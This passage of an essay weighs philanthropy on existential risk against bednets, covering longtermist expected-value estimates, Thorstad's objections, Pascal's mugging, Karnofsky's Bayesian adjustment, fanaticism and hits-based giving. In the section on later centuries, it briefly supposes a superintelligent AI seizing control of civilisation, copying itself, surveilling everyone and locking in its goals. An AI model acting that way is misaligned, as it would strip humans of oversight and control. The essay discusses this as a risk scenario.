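If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, roughly a million years, and 10 billion people live each century, there will be 10^14 future lives. The number could be 10^27 if people settle the solar system and 10^36 if they settle the Milky Way. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10^32 to the expected number. If such small chances count at full weight, the expected number therefore depends almost entirely on the largest scenario that a person takes seriously. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate and repeat the calculation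 with 10^18 and 10^14. The table shows how many lives, or their equivalent in value, they expect $100 to save.

| Use of the money | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^24 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

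With 10^14 future lives, only work on AI is estimated to do more good than bednets, and the AI estimate has the least certain inputs. Astronomers have good evidence that the chance of an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hitting Earth this century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill follow Newberry in assuming that such a collision would have a 1% chance of killing everyone and that a warning would have a 1 in 20 chance of helping. The figure in the pandemic row is the average of the two lower estimates by Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

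Greaves and MacAskill write that there is no hard quantitative evidence on AI risk. Experts tend to guess that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is between 1% and 10%, and Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% to be cautious. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully chosen work would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that their conclusion survives very pessimistic inputs. They suggest that AI work would be worse than bednets if there were 10^14 future lives at stake, the risk were 0.001%, and a billion dollars removed only 0.001% of that risk, but they consider this combination unreasonable. Less pessimistic inputs can also favor bednets. A donor who accepts 10^14 lives and a 0.1% risk, but thinks the billion dollars would prevent one catastrophe in a million instead of one in a hundred, gets 0.01 lives per $100 and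 should buy bednets. Neither estimate of how many catastrophes the money would prevent is based on measurement. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the issue is contentious and want more research on it.

They also need to count future wellbeing as heavily as present wellbeing, because even a modest preference for the present would defeat their argument. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such a preference. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh argues against it by pointing out that discounting lives at 5% a year implies that Christopher Columbus is worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. Economists have better reasons to discount money, since a dollar invested now will usually be worth more later.

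### If only people alive today count

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose a town has 100,000 people, and each would pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Removing that risk would save 10 lives in expectation and be worth $70 million to the town. That is $7 million per life, which economists call the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from surveys, from what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

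Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply it to disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures for the United States against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and assume it would cut the chance of such a disaster in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

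Because the world population is under 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that is an expected 181,500 lives saved. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount the total at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

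The price of a life here comes from observed behaviour, but the 0.1 points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a vast number of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. Under their most cautious assumptions, the package still pays for itself at about 0.06 points, so it would be worth funding even if the 0.1-point estimate were somewhat too high, but not if it were ten times too high.

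The argument about ordinary pandemics has firmer support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

Shulman and Thornley want governments to rely on this argument because they think the longtermist one would justify too much. If the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for a minuscule reduction in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it from office.

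Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a country should spend on AI risk alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, spreading the cost over 20 years gives about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

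That sum assumes the spending removes the whole risk, and Jones notes that the right amount depends on how effective the spending is. His full model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considers, with no weight on future generations, and Leigh reports that its baseline gives more than 8%. The simple version also applies the value of a statistical life to much larger risks than the ones economists measure it on, which are around 1 in 10,000. Nobody can keep paying at the same rate as risks grow. At that rate, removing a 10% risk would cost $1 million, which most people don't have.

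Valuing each such project separately and adding up the results can also give the wrong total. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, a society that has just removed one catastrophic threat can reasonably tolerate more risk elsewhere, so it should pay somewhat less to remove the next.

These results support much more government spending, but they don't settle where a private donor should give. A 0.1% chance of saving 5 billion lives saves 5 million lives in expectation, so Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $80,000 per life saved worldwide, or $16,000 if it reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1. Both figures are far below the $7 million a government will pay to save a life, but well above the $4,000 it costs a donor to save a child with bednets. The best measures in the package must cost less per life than the average, and a donor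 who persuades a government to fund them may do better still.

The same test applies to Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI. If a catastrophe would kill everyone and its initial risk is 0.1%, $1 billion that lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points saves about 80,000 living people in expectation, at $12,500 each. If the initial risk is 1% and the money cuts it by the same proportion, the cost falls to $1,250 each, well below that of bednets. A donor who cares only about people alive today could rank AI above or below malaria, depending on which risk estimate she believes.

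### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully, and still denies that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model. Every century that humanity survives has value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is

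v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose that a donor removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gains this century, worth v, and an expected future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The donor has therefore added

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out. The higher it is, the more likely a donor who removes a tenth of it is to save humanity, but the shorter the future they save is likely to be.

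| Risk per century | Expected value of the future | Risk removed if f is 10% | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 2 percentage points | 0.1v |
| 1% | 99v | 0.1 percentage points | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 0.01 percentage points | 0.1v |

Even a donor who eliminated all of this century's risk would add only v, one century's worth of human life. That is an enormous amount of good, but Bostrom, like Greaves and MacAskill, was counting on millions of centuries or more. In Buffett's arithmetic about nuclear attack, too, cutting the risk by a percentage point is worth most when the remaining risk is low.

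The objection is awkward for people who think the danger is high. The philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. If that risk continued in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about five more. Even the smallest future in Greaves and MacAskill's table has 10^14 lives. At 10 billion lives a century, a constant risk would have to be about 1 in 10,000 per century to leave that many, so later centuries would have to be far safer than Ord thinks this one is.

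With a constant risk of 1 in 6, their pandemic figure falls from 0.02 lives per $100 to about 0.00001. Their AI figure falls from 100 to 0.06, which is still more than twice the figure for bednets. The AI figure would be about 6 if AI risk were 10%, as Ord believes, and $1 billion still removed 1% of it. So the trillions disappear under Thorstad's model, but spending on AI risk may still save more lives per dollar than spending on malaria. The result depends on how much risk $1 billion can remove, which is the number with the least evidence behind it.

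### Will later centuries be safer?

The most common reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils". On this view, people have acquired the power to destroy themselves before acquiring the wisdom or institutions to control it, and the risk will fall to almost nothing once they have acquired those too. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and a much smaller number, s, in every later century. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk then adds f × (1/6) × v/s, which is about 17fv if s is 1% and about 167,000fv if s is one in a million.

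Work on existential risk has astronomical value only if the risk falls a very long way and does so soon. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the chance of surviving the 19 after this one is only about 3%, and most of the gain disappears.

Ord argues that such high risk cannot last, because humanity will either bring it under control or die out. That is true, but we can't infer from it which will happen. New technologies might keep bringing new dangers, as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses did. Greaves and MacAskill describe one way risk could fall quickly. A superintelligent AI system that gained control of civilisation could copy itself, watch everything and keep its goals in place for as long as civilisation lasts. Such a future would be stable, but whether it would be good depends on those goals.

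A defender of astronomical value can also argue that she needn't be confident that the time of perils will end. If she gives a 1% chance that it ends after this century and risk then falls to one in a million, that possibility adds about 1,700fv. Given Thorstad's objection, she must then admit that nearly all the value comes from one optimistic scenario, and explain why she gives that scenario a 1% chance rather than a millionth of 1%.

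Settling space could lower the risk. If ten settlements each faced an independent 1 in 6 chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about 1 in 60 million. An asteroid or a pandemic might strike one world and spare the rest, but a war or a hostile AI system could spread between them, so the chances might not be independent. People would also have to last long enough to build settlements that could survive without Earth.

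Another reply is that centuries may become more valuable as populations and living standards grow. If the first century is worth v, the next 2v, the next 3v and so on, removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds fv/r. If the risk r is 1 in 6 per century, that is 6fv, a modest improvement. If settlement spread outwards at a steady speed, value might increase with the cube of time, and the gain would be about 1,100fv. At the same risk, the sum becomes infinite if value grows by at least 20% every century forever. The value of growth therefore depends on how long it can continue, and constant high risk makes the later stages unlikely.

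A donor might instead hope to lower the risk in every century, perhaps by founding a lasting institution, though few institutions last even one century. Permanently removing a fraction f of the risk adds (v/r) × f/(1 − f). With a risk of 1 in 6, permanently removing a tenth of it adds two thirds of v. That is over six times as much as removing a tenth for one century, but far from astronomical.

### Other corrections to the arithmetic

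Thorstad makes three further criticisms in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024). One is that the risk in a single century should not be confused with the total risk over the whole future. Raising humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by even a millionth of a percentage point is harder than it sounds. A billion years is 10 million centuries, and for humanity to have even that tiny chance of surviving them all, the average risk per century would have to be less than about two in a million. A grant that improves safety for the next hundred years cannot achieve that by itself.

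He also objects to calculating the benefit of removing one danger while ignoring the rest. Preventing an extinction by disease gives humanity 1.6 million more years only if nothing else kills it first. If the total risk is 1 in 6 per century, a population of 10 billion can expect about 6 × 10^12 more life-years after surviving this threat, instead of the 10^16 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use in their table. Their cost per life-year then rises by a factor of about 1,700, to roughly $200 to $8,300 for the survey-based range and $30,000 to $83,000 for the estimate from past attacks and wars. By comparison, bednets cost about $80 per life-year if saving a life costs $4,000 and adds 50 years.

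The third criticism is that the calculations assume a population as large as the Earth can support. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that some researchers expect the population to shrink indefinitely after 2100. If the number of lives halved each century, starting from 10 billion in this one, all later centuries together would contain only another 10 billion. The trend could reverse, and a small chance of a vast population would still raise the expected number of lives a great deal.

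### If the unborn have no claim

Person-affecting views of ethics hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist aren't worse off, so on these views extinction is bad only for those it kills. Parfit's judgement about the two wars then fails, and the far-future figures for asteroids and pandemics no longer count.

In 2003, Bostrom estimated how much people already alive would lose from extinction. If they won't survive to see the galaxies settled, they would each lose about 40 years of life on average. He placed that loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk would be very important but wouldn't override every other cause. If they might live long enough to benefit from settlement, perhaps because medicine halts ageing, they have far more to lose. They would also have a reason to want faster progress, since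 some of them will die of old age before the technology is made safe.

Greaves and MacAskill think their argument still holds for AI. In many of the scenarios that worry them, AI systems or a dictator take control, but a huge population still exists for a very long time. Better AI policy would then improve those lives rather than affect whether they exist. On some person-affecting views, this still doesn't count as an improvement, because different policies would lead to different people being born, and the people in one future are no better or worse off than they would have been in the other.

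The calculation can also come out negative. All the large totals assume that future lives will, on average, be well worth living. If those lives would contain more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction would do harm, though making a bad future less bad would still do good. Leigh raises a similar question about animals, which outnumber us by at least 1,000 to 1 even if we count only vertebrates that can feel. He cites an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, and that human survival may be valuable for them mainly because people might eventually learn to help.

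## Whether to act on small and uncertain probabilities

Estimates of the value of donations to reduce existential risk usually multiply a very large number of lives by a very small probability. In expected value, a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 10 billion people counts the same as saving one person for certain. Many people who accept expected value calculations for malaria or lead poisoning won't act on them when the probability is this small. Some distrust the numbers, and others would refuse even if every number were exact.

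### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun. The mugger instead offers to bring back ten times as much money tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, so he refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the amount, which at those odds would return twice Pascal's money on average. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres and so finds the larger promise less believable.

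The mugger then claims to have magical powers, so that no promise is too large for him to keep. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the man will keep his word, at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10^16. He values his life by the number of happy days in it, and his 10 livres are worth one such day. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is

10^18 × 1/10^16 − 1 = 99 happy days.

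Pascal can't find a mistake in the arithmetic, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had put the probability at 1 in 10^20, the mugger could have offered 10^22 days.

Bostrom took the problem from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people if the demand is refused. Each extra arrow in this notation repeats the previous operation. 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

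Yudkowsky chose 3^^^^3 because it is enormous but takes only a few symbols to write. A common way to assign probabilities is to treat a hypothesis as less likely the longer its shortest description is. If each extra binary digit of description halves the probability, 100 extra digits reduce it by a factor of about 10^30, which is far too little to offset a threat against 3^^^^3 people. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about an AI system that calculated this way, since it would have no common sense to stop it. He would not have paid the five dollars himself, but he admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

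One reader replied that paying might be as likely to kill the people as to save them, so the two chances cancel. They cancel only if they are exactly equal, because with stakes that large, even a slight difference matters a great deal. Another reader pointed out that paying such a mugger will soon attract many more.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* brings the story closer to philanthropy by replacing the mugger's magic with an argument from research on existential risk. In a pub, the mugger asks for a pint. He argues that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, which leaves room for about 10 quadrillion future people. If the pint costs $4 and bednets save a life for every $4,000 spent, the same $4 spent on bednets would save a thousandth of a life. Buying the pint is better, in expectation, if it has more than a 1 in 10^19 chance of preventing extinction, and nobody can show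 that the chance is lower.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Several years before he changed his mind about AI, Karnofsky often met people who argued that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would give them the highest expected value. He answered them in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

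He objected that they gave a wild guess the same weight as a well-tested estimate. Suppose a man can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If he takes the guess literally, he should let the child drown and fund the research instead.

Karnofsky's remedy resembles the way the website BeerAdvocate ranks beers. The site in effect gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5, and then adds the real ones. A beer with three 5-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The second beer ranks higher despite its lower average because far more evidence supports its rating.

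A donor can treat charities in the same way. She starts with a prior, which is what she would expect of a charity before seeing any estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, her new expected value is an average of the two weighted by their reliability:

(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

Here m is the mean of the prior and s is its standard deviation, which measures how widely charities vary. The estimate is x, and the standard deviation of its error is e. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.

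Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a charity is worth 1,000, but the estimate is so rough that its error is also 1,000. The new expected value is

(1 + 1,000/1,000,000) ÷ (1 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1.001.

The estimate has changed almost nothing. How much it should count depends on the size of its error:

| Error in an estimate of 1,000 | New expected value |
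|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 100 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 500.5 |

If the error grows in proportion to the claim, a larger claim counts for less. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 raises the expected value to 1.09, more than the estimate of 1,000 did. Karnofsky's version uses a prior with a mean of 0, so a claim of X is worth X/(X² + 1). He liked this result. He thought a threat to harm one person deserved more attention than a threat to harm 100, and both deserved more than a threat to harm an unimaginable number.

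The adjustment is also much harsher than the usual caution of applying a fixed discount. A donor who thinks an estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless might multiply it by 0.0001 and consider that very conservative, but the mugger can offset any fixed discount by promising more.

Toby Ord agreed in the comments that raw estimates need adjusting, but said this is a reason to calculate expected value properly rather than to stop maximising it. Amodei thought the disagreement was more practical. He wrote that maximising expected value might be the right goal in principle, but that writing out the probabilities and payoffs is often a bad way to reach it because people can't estimate them well enough.

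### If the prior has a fat tail

The figure of 1.001 depends heavily on using a bell curve as the prior. Under that prior, a charity whose true value is 1,000 would be 999 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of finding one is less than 1 in 10^200,000. A donor who starts with this prior has practically ruled out an outstanding charity before looking at any. Yet the US government will pay at least $7 million to save a life, while bednets save one for about $4,000, so the best use of money can be well over 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one.

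A fat-tailed prior leaves more room for extreme values. Karnofsky mentions one option, the log-normal distribution, in which charities differ by multiples. Suppose a typical charity is worth 1 and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Before the donor sees any estimate, her expected value for a charity is about 14, because a few excellent charities pull up the average. An estimate of 1,000 raises it to about 120 if the estimate's error is a factor of ten, and to about 22 if the error is a factor of 1,000. Rough estimates still count for less than precise ones, but she can no longer ignore them.

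With an even fatter tail, the adjustment no longer protects her from the mugger. If a charity ten times as good is exactly a tenth as likely, each tenfold step adds the same amount to expected value, no matter how large the payoffs get. If it is more than a tenth as likely, the largest payoffs she can imagine account for most of the expected value. Ord thought neither a normal nor a log-normal prior was correct for the mugger, but he didn't say which prior was.

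Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the choice of prior matters even for ordinary health charities. He started from a published estimate of roughly $100 per life saved for work on schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed it described the top 5% of such charities. If the middle 95% of them vary by a factor of 10,000, a donor should expect a charity in the field to save a life for about $4,500, compared with about $260 if they vary only by a factor of ten. Barry thought the choice of prior was the real disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which relied more on published estimates.

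For existential risk, it isn't clear which past cases a donor should base her prior on. The record of research charities might make her hopeful, unlike the record of people predicting the end of the world. Karnofsky said he couldn't usefully state his own prior for charity and relied partly on intuition. He has a good argument for discounting rough estimates, but the size of the discount depends on judgement, and a donor can reach almost any answer she likes by choosing a suitable prior.

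### The optimizer's curse

A donor who compares many causes and picks the one with the highest estimate also tends to overestimate its value, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This is because an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error favours the cause. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The EA Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks it will usually be disappointed.

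The effect is larger when there are more options and rougher estimates. Suppose a donor looks at 20 causes, all of them truly worth 1:

- ten well-studied causes, error 0.1: the highest estimate averages 1 + 1.54 × 0.1 ≈ 1.15
- ten neglected causes, error 5: the highest estimate averages 1 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 8.7

The highest of ten draws from a standard bell curve is, on average, 1.54. A neglected cause will almost always top her list, with an estimate nearly nine times too high, even though it is no better than the rest.

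Neglected causes tend to have the roughest estimates because few people have studied them. Donors who accept the second premise, that neglected problems offer more per dollar, are therefore drawn to the causes where estimation error is largest. Further study can greatly lower an estimate, as it did for the risk from asteroids once astronomers had searched for the large ones.

Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of Bayesian correction as Karnofsky and call it "disciplined skepticism". With a prior of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, it lowers the estimate of 8.7 to about 1.3.

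The expected disappointment from the curse shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler confirmed in their 2007 correction to their simulation results. If existential risk is 1,000 times as good a cause as malaria, it will probably still come first after a donor corrects for the curse. She can also reduce the error by investigating causes before she gives on a large scale, as Open Philanthropy did for years, but she cannot observe how often humanity goes extinct.

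### Fanaticism

Even a donor who knew all the probabilities exactly would still have to decide whether to act on them. Decision theorists use the word "fanaticism" for the view that even the tiniest chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good that is certain.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) starts with a donor who has $2,000. If she gives it to a bednet charity, she will certainly save a life. She could instead fund speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. There is a minute chance that the research would succeed only because of her gift, and that people would eventually use it to sustain infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that he intuitively favours the bednet charity.

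He doesn't think the intuition deserves much trust, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false match rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

The more important part of his case is what people must believe if they reject fanaticism. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents the difficulty as a story. A dying woman has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each trade multiplies the prize by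 ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than 1 chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night.

There are three ways to respond to the devil, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory implies at least one of them. On a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as what Wilkinson calls fanatical, the last ticket is better than the first. On a timid theory, some trade along the way is not worth making, however large the prize. The third response is that every trade is worth making but the last ticket is still not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A donor without transitivity would find it hard to rank causes at all, which the six-step argument requires her to do.

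Timidity is hard to defend in detail, though it sounds sensible. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer changes it so that in 99 out of 100 cases where it would have worked it saves 10,000, and in the other case it saves 999. This is surely an improvement, since at worst the machine saves one fewer person. The engineer keeps making similar changes, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who holds a timid theory can deny that this machine is better than the original, but must then deny that at least one of the changes was an improvement.

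The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how much value there can be. The importance of helping people today then depends on how close the universe's total value already is to that limit. Wilkinson objects that a donor might have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity, because the happiness of people who died thousands of years ago would affect which gift was best. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that whatever happened long ago in distant galaxies can't make it trivial to help hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

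The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a more direct solution, ignoring probabilities below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested this in a 1714 letter. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a very long series of choices, but that people live only once and don't have time for such a series.

The proposal runs into trouble because any outcome can be divided into less likely ones. If the devil offers ten happy years with probability 1/2, those years could go in billions of slightly different ways, each very unlikely. Someone who ignored each of these would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, taken together. Their version avoids this problem but is still timid, and so has the drawbacks of timidity.

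Wilkinson also points out that many people make moral decisions, so even if one person's long shots never succeed, some of the others' will. He concedes that this doesn't refute Monton, since a donor could reasonably care about what she herself achieves.

Recklessness should particularly trouble donors who fund work on existential risk. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every certain finite good. A donor who accepts this has no reason to stop at AI safety or pandemic preparedness. She should look for the project with the best chance of an infinite payoff, perhaps the positronium research, and that stranger project would displace the existential risk work she was persuaded to fund. It is also hard to be only slightly reckless. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the reckless theory is right, and weighs moral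 theories by expected value, will end up acting as if she were sure of it.

According to a summary of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill count fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism. Wilkinson's arguments and the devil's trades make fanaticism harder to reject than most people expect. It is still hard to accept, and someone who finds the last ticket absurd may reasonably conclude that one of the earlier steps was wrong, even if she can't say which.

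### Cluelessness

All of these arguments depend on the donor knowing which act might bring about the good result. Hilary Greaves has also written about a more basic uncertainty, called cluelessness, in which people can't tell whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad.

Some cases of this are harmless. If a man stops to help someone cross the road, he delays a few drivers by seconds, which may change when they conceive children and therefore who is born. One of their descendants might become a tyrant, or might stop a tyrant from taking power. He has no more reason to expect one than the other, so he can treat the two as cancelling out.

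Greaves is more worried about cases with real reasons on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh. Bednets save children, which affects the size of later populations. A larger population might produce more inventions, or it might put more pressure on land and the climate. Donors to existential risk work face the same difficulty, because some grants might raise the risk they are supposed to lower.

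Suppose a grant of $10 million has a 3 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction and a 2 in 10 million chance of causing it. The net reduction in extinction risk is 1 in 10 million, which for 8 billion people is 800 lives saved in expectation. If the donor has the two figures the wrong way round, the grant causes 800 deaths in expectation. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Counting future generations makes both the gain and the loss larger but doesn't help the donor tell which to expect.

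In these cases, the evidence may support a wide range of guesses equally well, some in favour of the grant and some against it. A donor may then have no single best guess to act on, and if she considers the whole range, she may be unable to rank the grant above doing nothing.

Cluelessness about long-run effects is a weak argument for returning to malaria prevention, since the long-run effects of bednets are unpredictable too. It favours bednets only for donors who have some reason to set the distant future aside. It does give donors a reason to distinguish between projects meant to reduce existential risk. A telescope that searches for asteroids has few obvious ways to cause a catastrophe, while research on dangerous pathogens has several.

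### The size of the risk and the effect of a gift

People who fund this work usually reply that the probabilities involved aren't tiny. The EA Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging compares such causes to ordinary long shots like voting. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* similarly objects that people have begun to use "Pascal's Mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with high stakes.

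This reply is fair about the size of the danger from AI. The 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe that the median AI researcher gave may well be wrong, but it is far larger than the 1 in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gave the mugger. A society doesn't need an unusual theory of value to take a 5% chance of disaster seriously. The reply is much weaker for asteroids. On the figures Greaves and MacAskill use, the chance that one more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth this century and kill everyone is about 1 in 15 billion.

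However, what matters to a donor is the probability that her gift averts the catastrophe, which is always much smaller than the probability of the catastrophe itself. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of the risk from AI. If the effect is proportional to the money, the chance that a gift averts the catastrophe is as follows.

| Gift | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
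|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even at the higher risk, a $1,000 gift almost certainly changes nothing, but that alone doesn't make it a mistake. A $4 gift for bednets has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a life, and people don't generally dismiss it as a case of Pascal's mugging.

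Unlike gifts for bednets, though, gifts to AI safety mostly succeed or fail together. If a million people each give $4 for bednets, they will save about 1,000 lives between them, and the total is fairly predictable because the gifts help different children. A million people who each give $1,000 to AI safety are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe. If the risk is 10%, there is a 99.9% chance that their $1 billion makes no difference to whether it happens. Wilkinson's reply to Monton, that long shots work out on average across many people, is therefore less comforting here.

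A rule of ignoring small probabilities also has strange results here. Suppose the risk is 10% and donors ignore any chance below 1 in a million. The rule permits a donor with $10 million to fund the work but not 10,000 donors with $1,000 each, though together they could buy the same thing. The smaller donors could avoid this by judging their gifts as parts of a joint effort. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities need not defeat the case for helping future generations, and much depends on whether a donor considers her own gift or everyone's. A donor who considers everyone's gifts has partly abandoned marginal reasoning, since the first premise concerns what her own next dollar would do.

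For someone willing to maximise expected value, work on AI can still do more good than bednets even if the stakes aren't astronomical, but whether it does depends heavily on how much of the risk the money removes. Surveys of AI researchers can't settle this, because they estimate how likely the catastrophe is, not how much a billion dollars would reduce that likelihood. Karnofsky's adjustment therefore applies most strongly to the effect of the money, and a donor who is quite sure that the danger is real may still have to heavily discount her estimate of how much she can reduce it.

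## Giving as venture investing

A donor who can't tell whether any one grant will lower a risk can fund many long shots and hope that a few succeed on a huge scale. Karnofsky called this hits-based giving in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He compared it with venture capital, in which investors buy stakes in many young companies and make most of their money from a few.

### The case for hits, and the tests it drops

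Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He cited past gifts that had done enormous good. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, a rise in harvests often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated version of Karnofsky's essay, adds the March of Dimes, a charity that backed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine when many scientists were sceptical.

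Philanthropists may also be better placed than others to take such risks. They don't have to make a profit or win votes, so they can wait decades for a result and back ideas that only a specialist would recognise as important.

To leave room for hits, Karnofsky dropped several of the usual tests of a grant. He didn't require strong evidence, because it takes money to gather, and an idea that already has it is probably not neglected. He didn't defer to experts, though he thought it a bad sign if none of them agreed. He was willing to fund controversial work, since controversy was partly why governments had neglected the pill. Staff could support grants they couldn't fully justify in writing, and could support projects run by their friends if they disclosed the friendship to the people making the decision.

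These tests also catch bad grants. Karnofsky instead relied on the judgement of a few people who knew a field very well, and asked them to consider the best and worst plausible results. He admitted that outsiders would often think such a funder overconfident, and that there was a real risk they would be right. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy also stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the groups it funded, which left outsiders with one less way to check its judgement.

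The updated version is stricter. Coefficient Giving now tries to fund only groups with clear goals and visible outputs. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, and sees this as a reason to sometimes choose the safer grant.

### Ten grants

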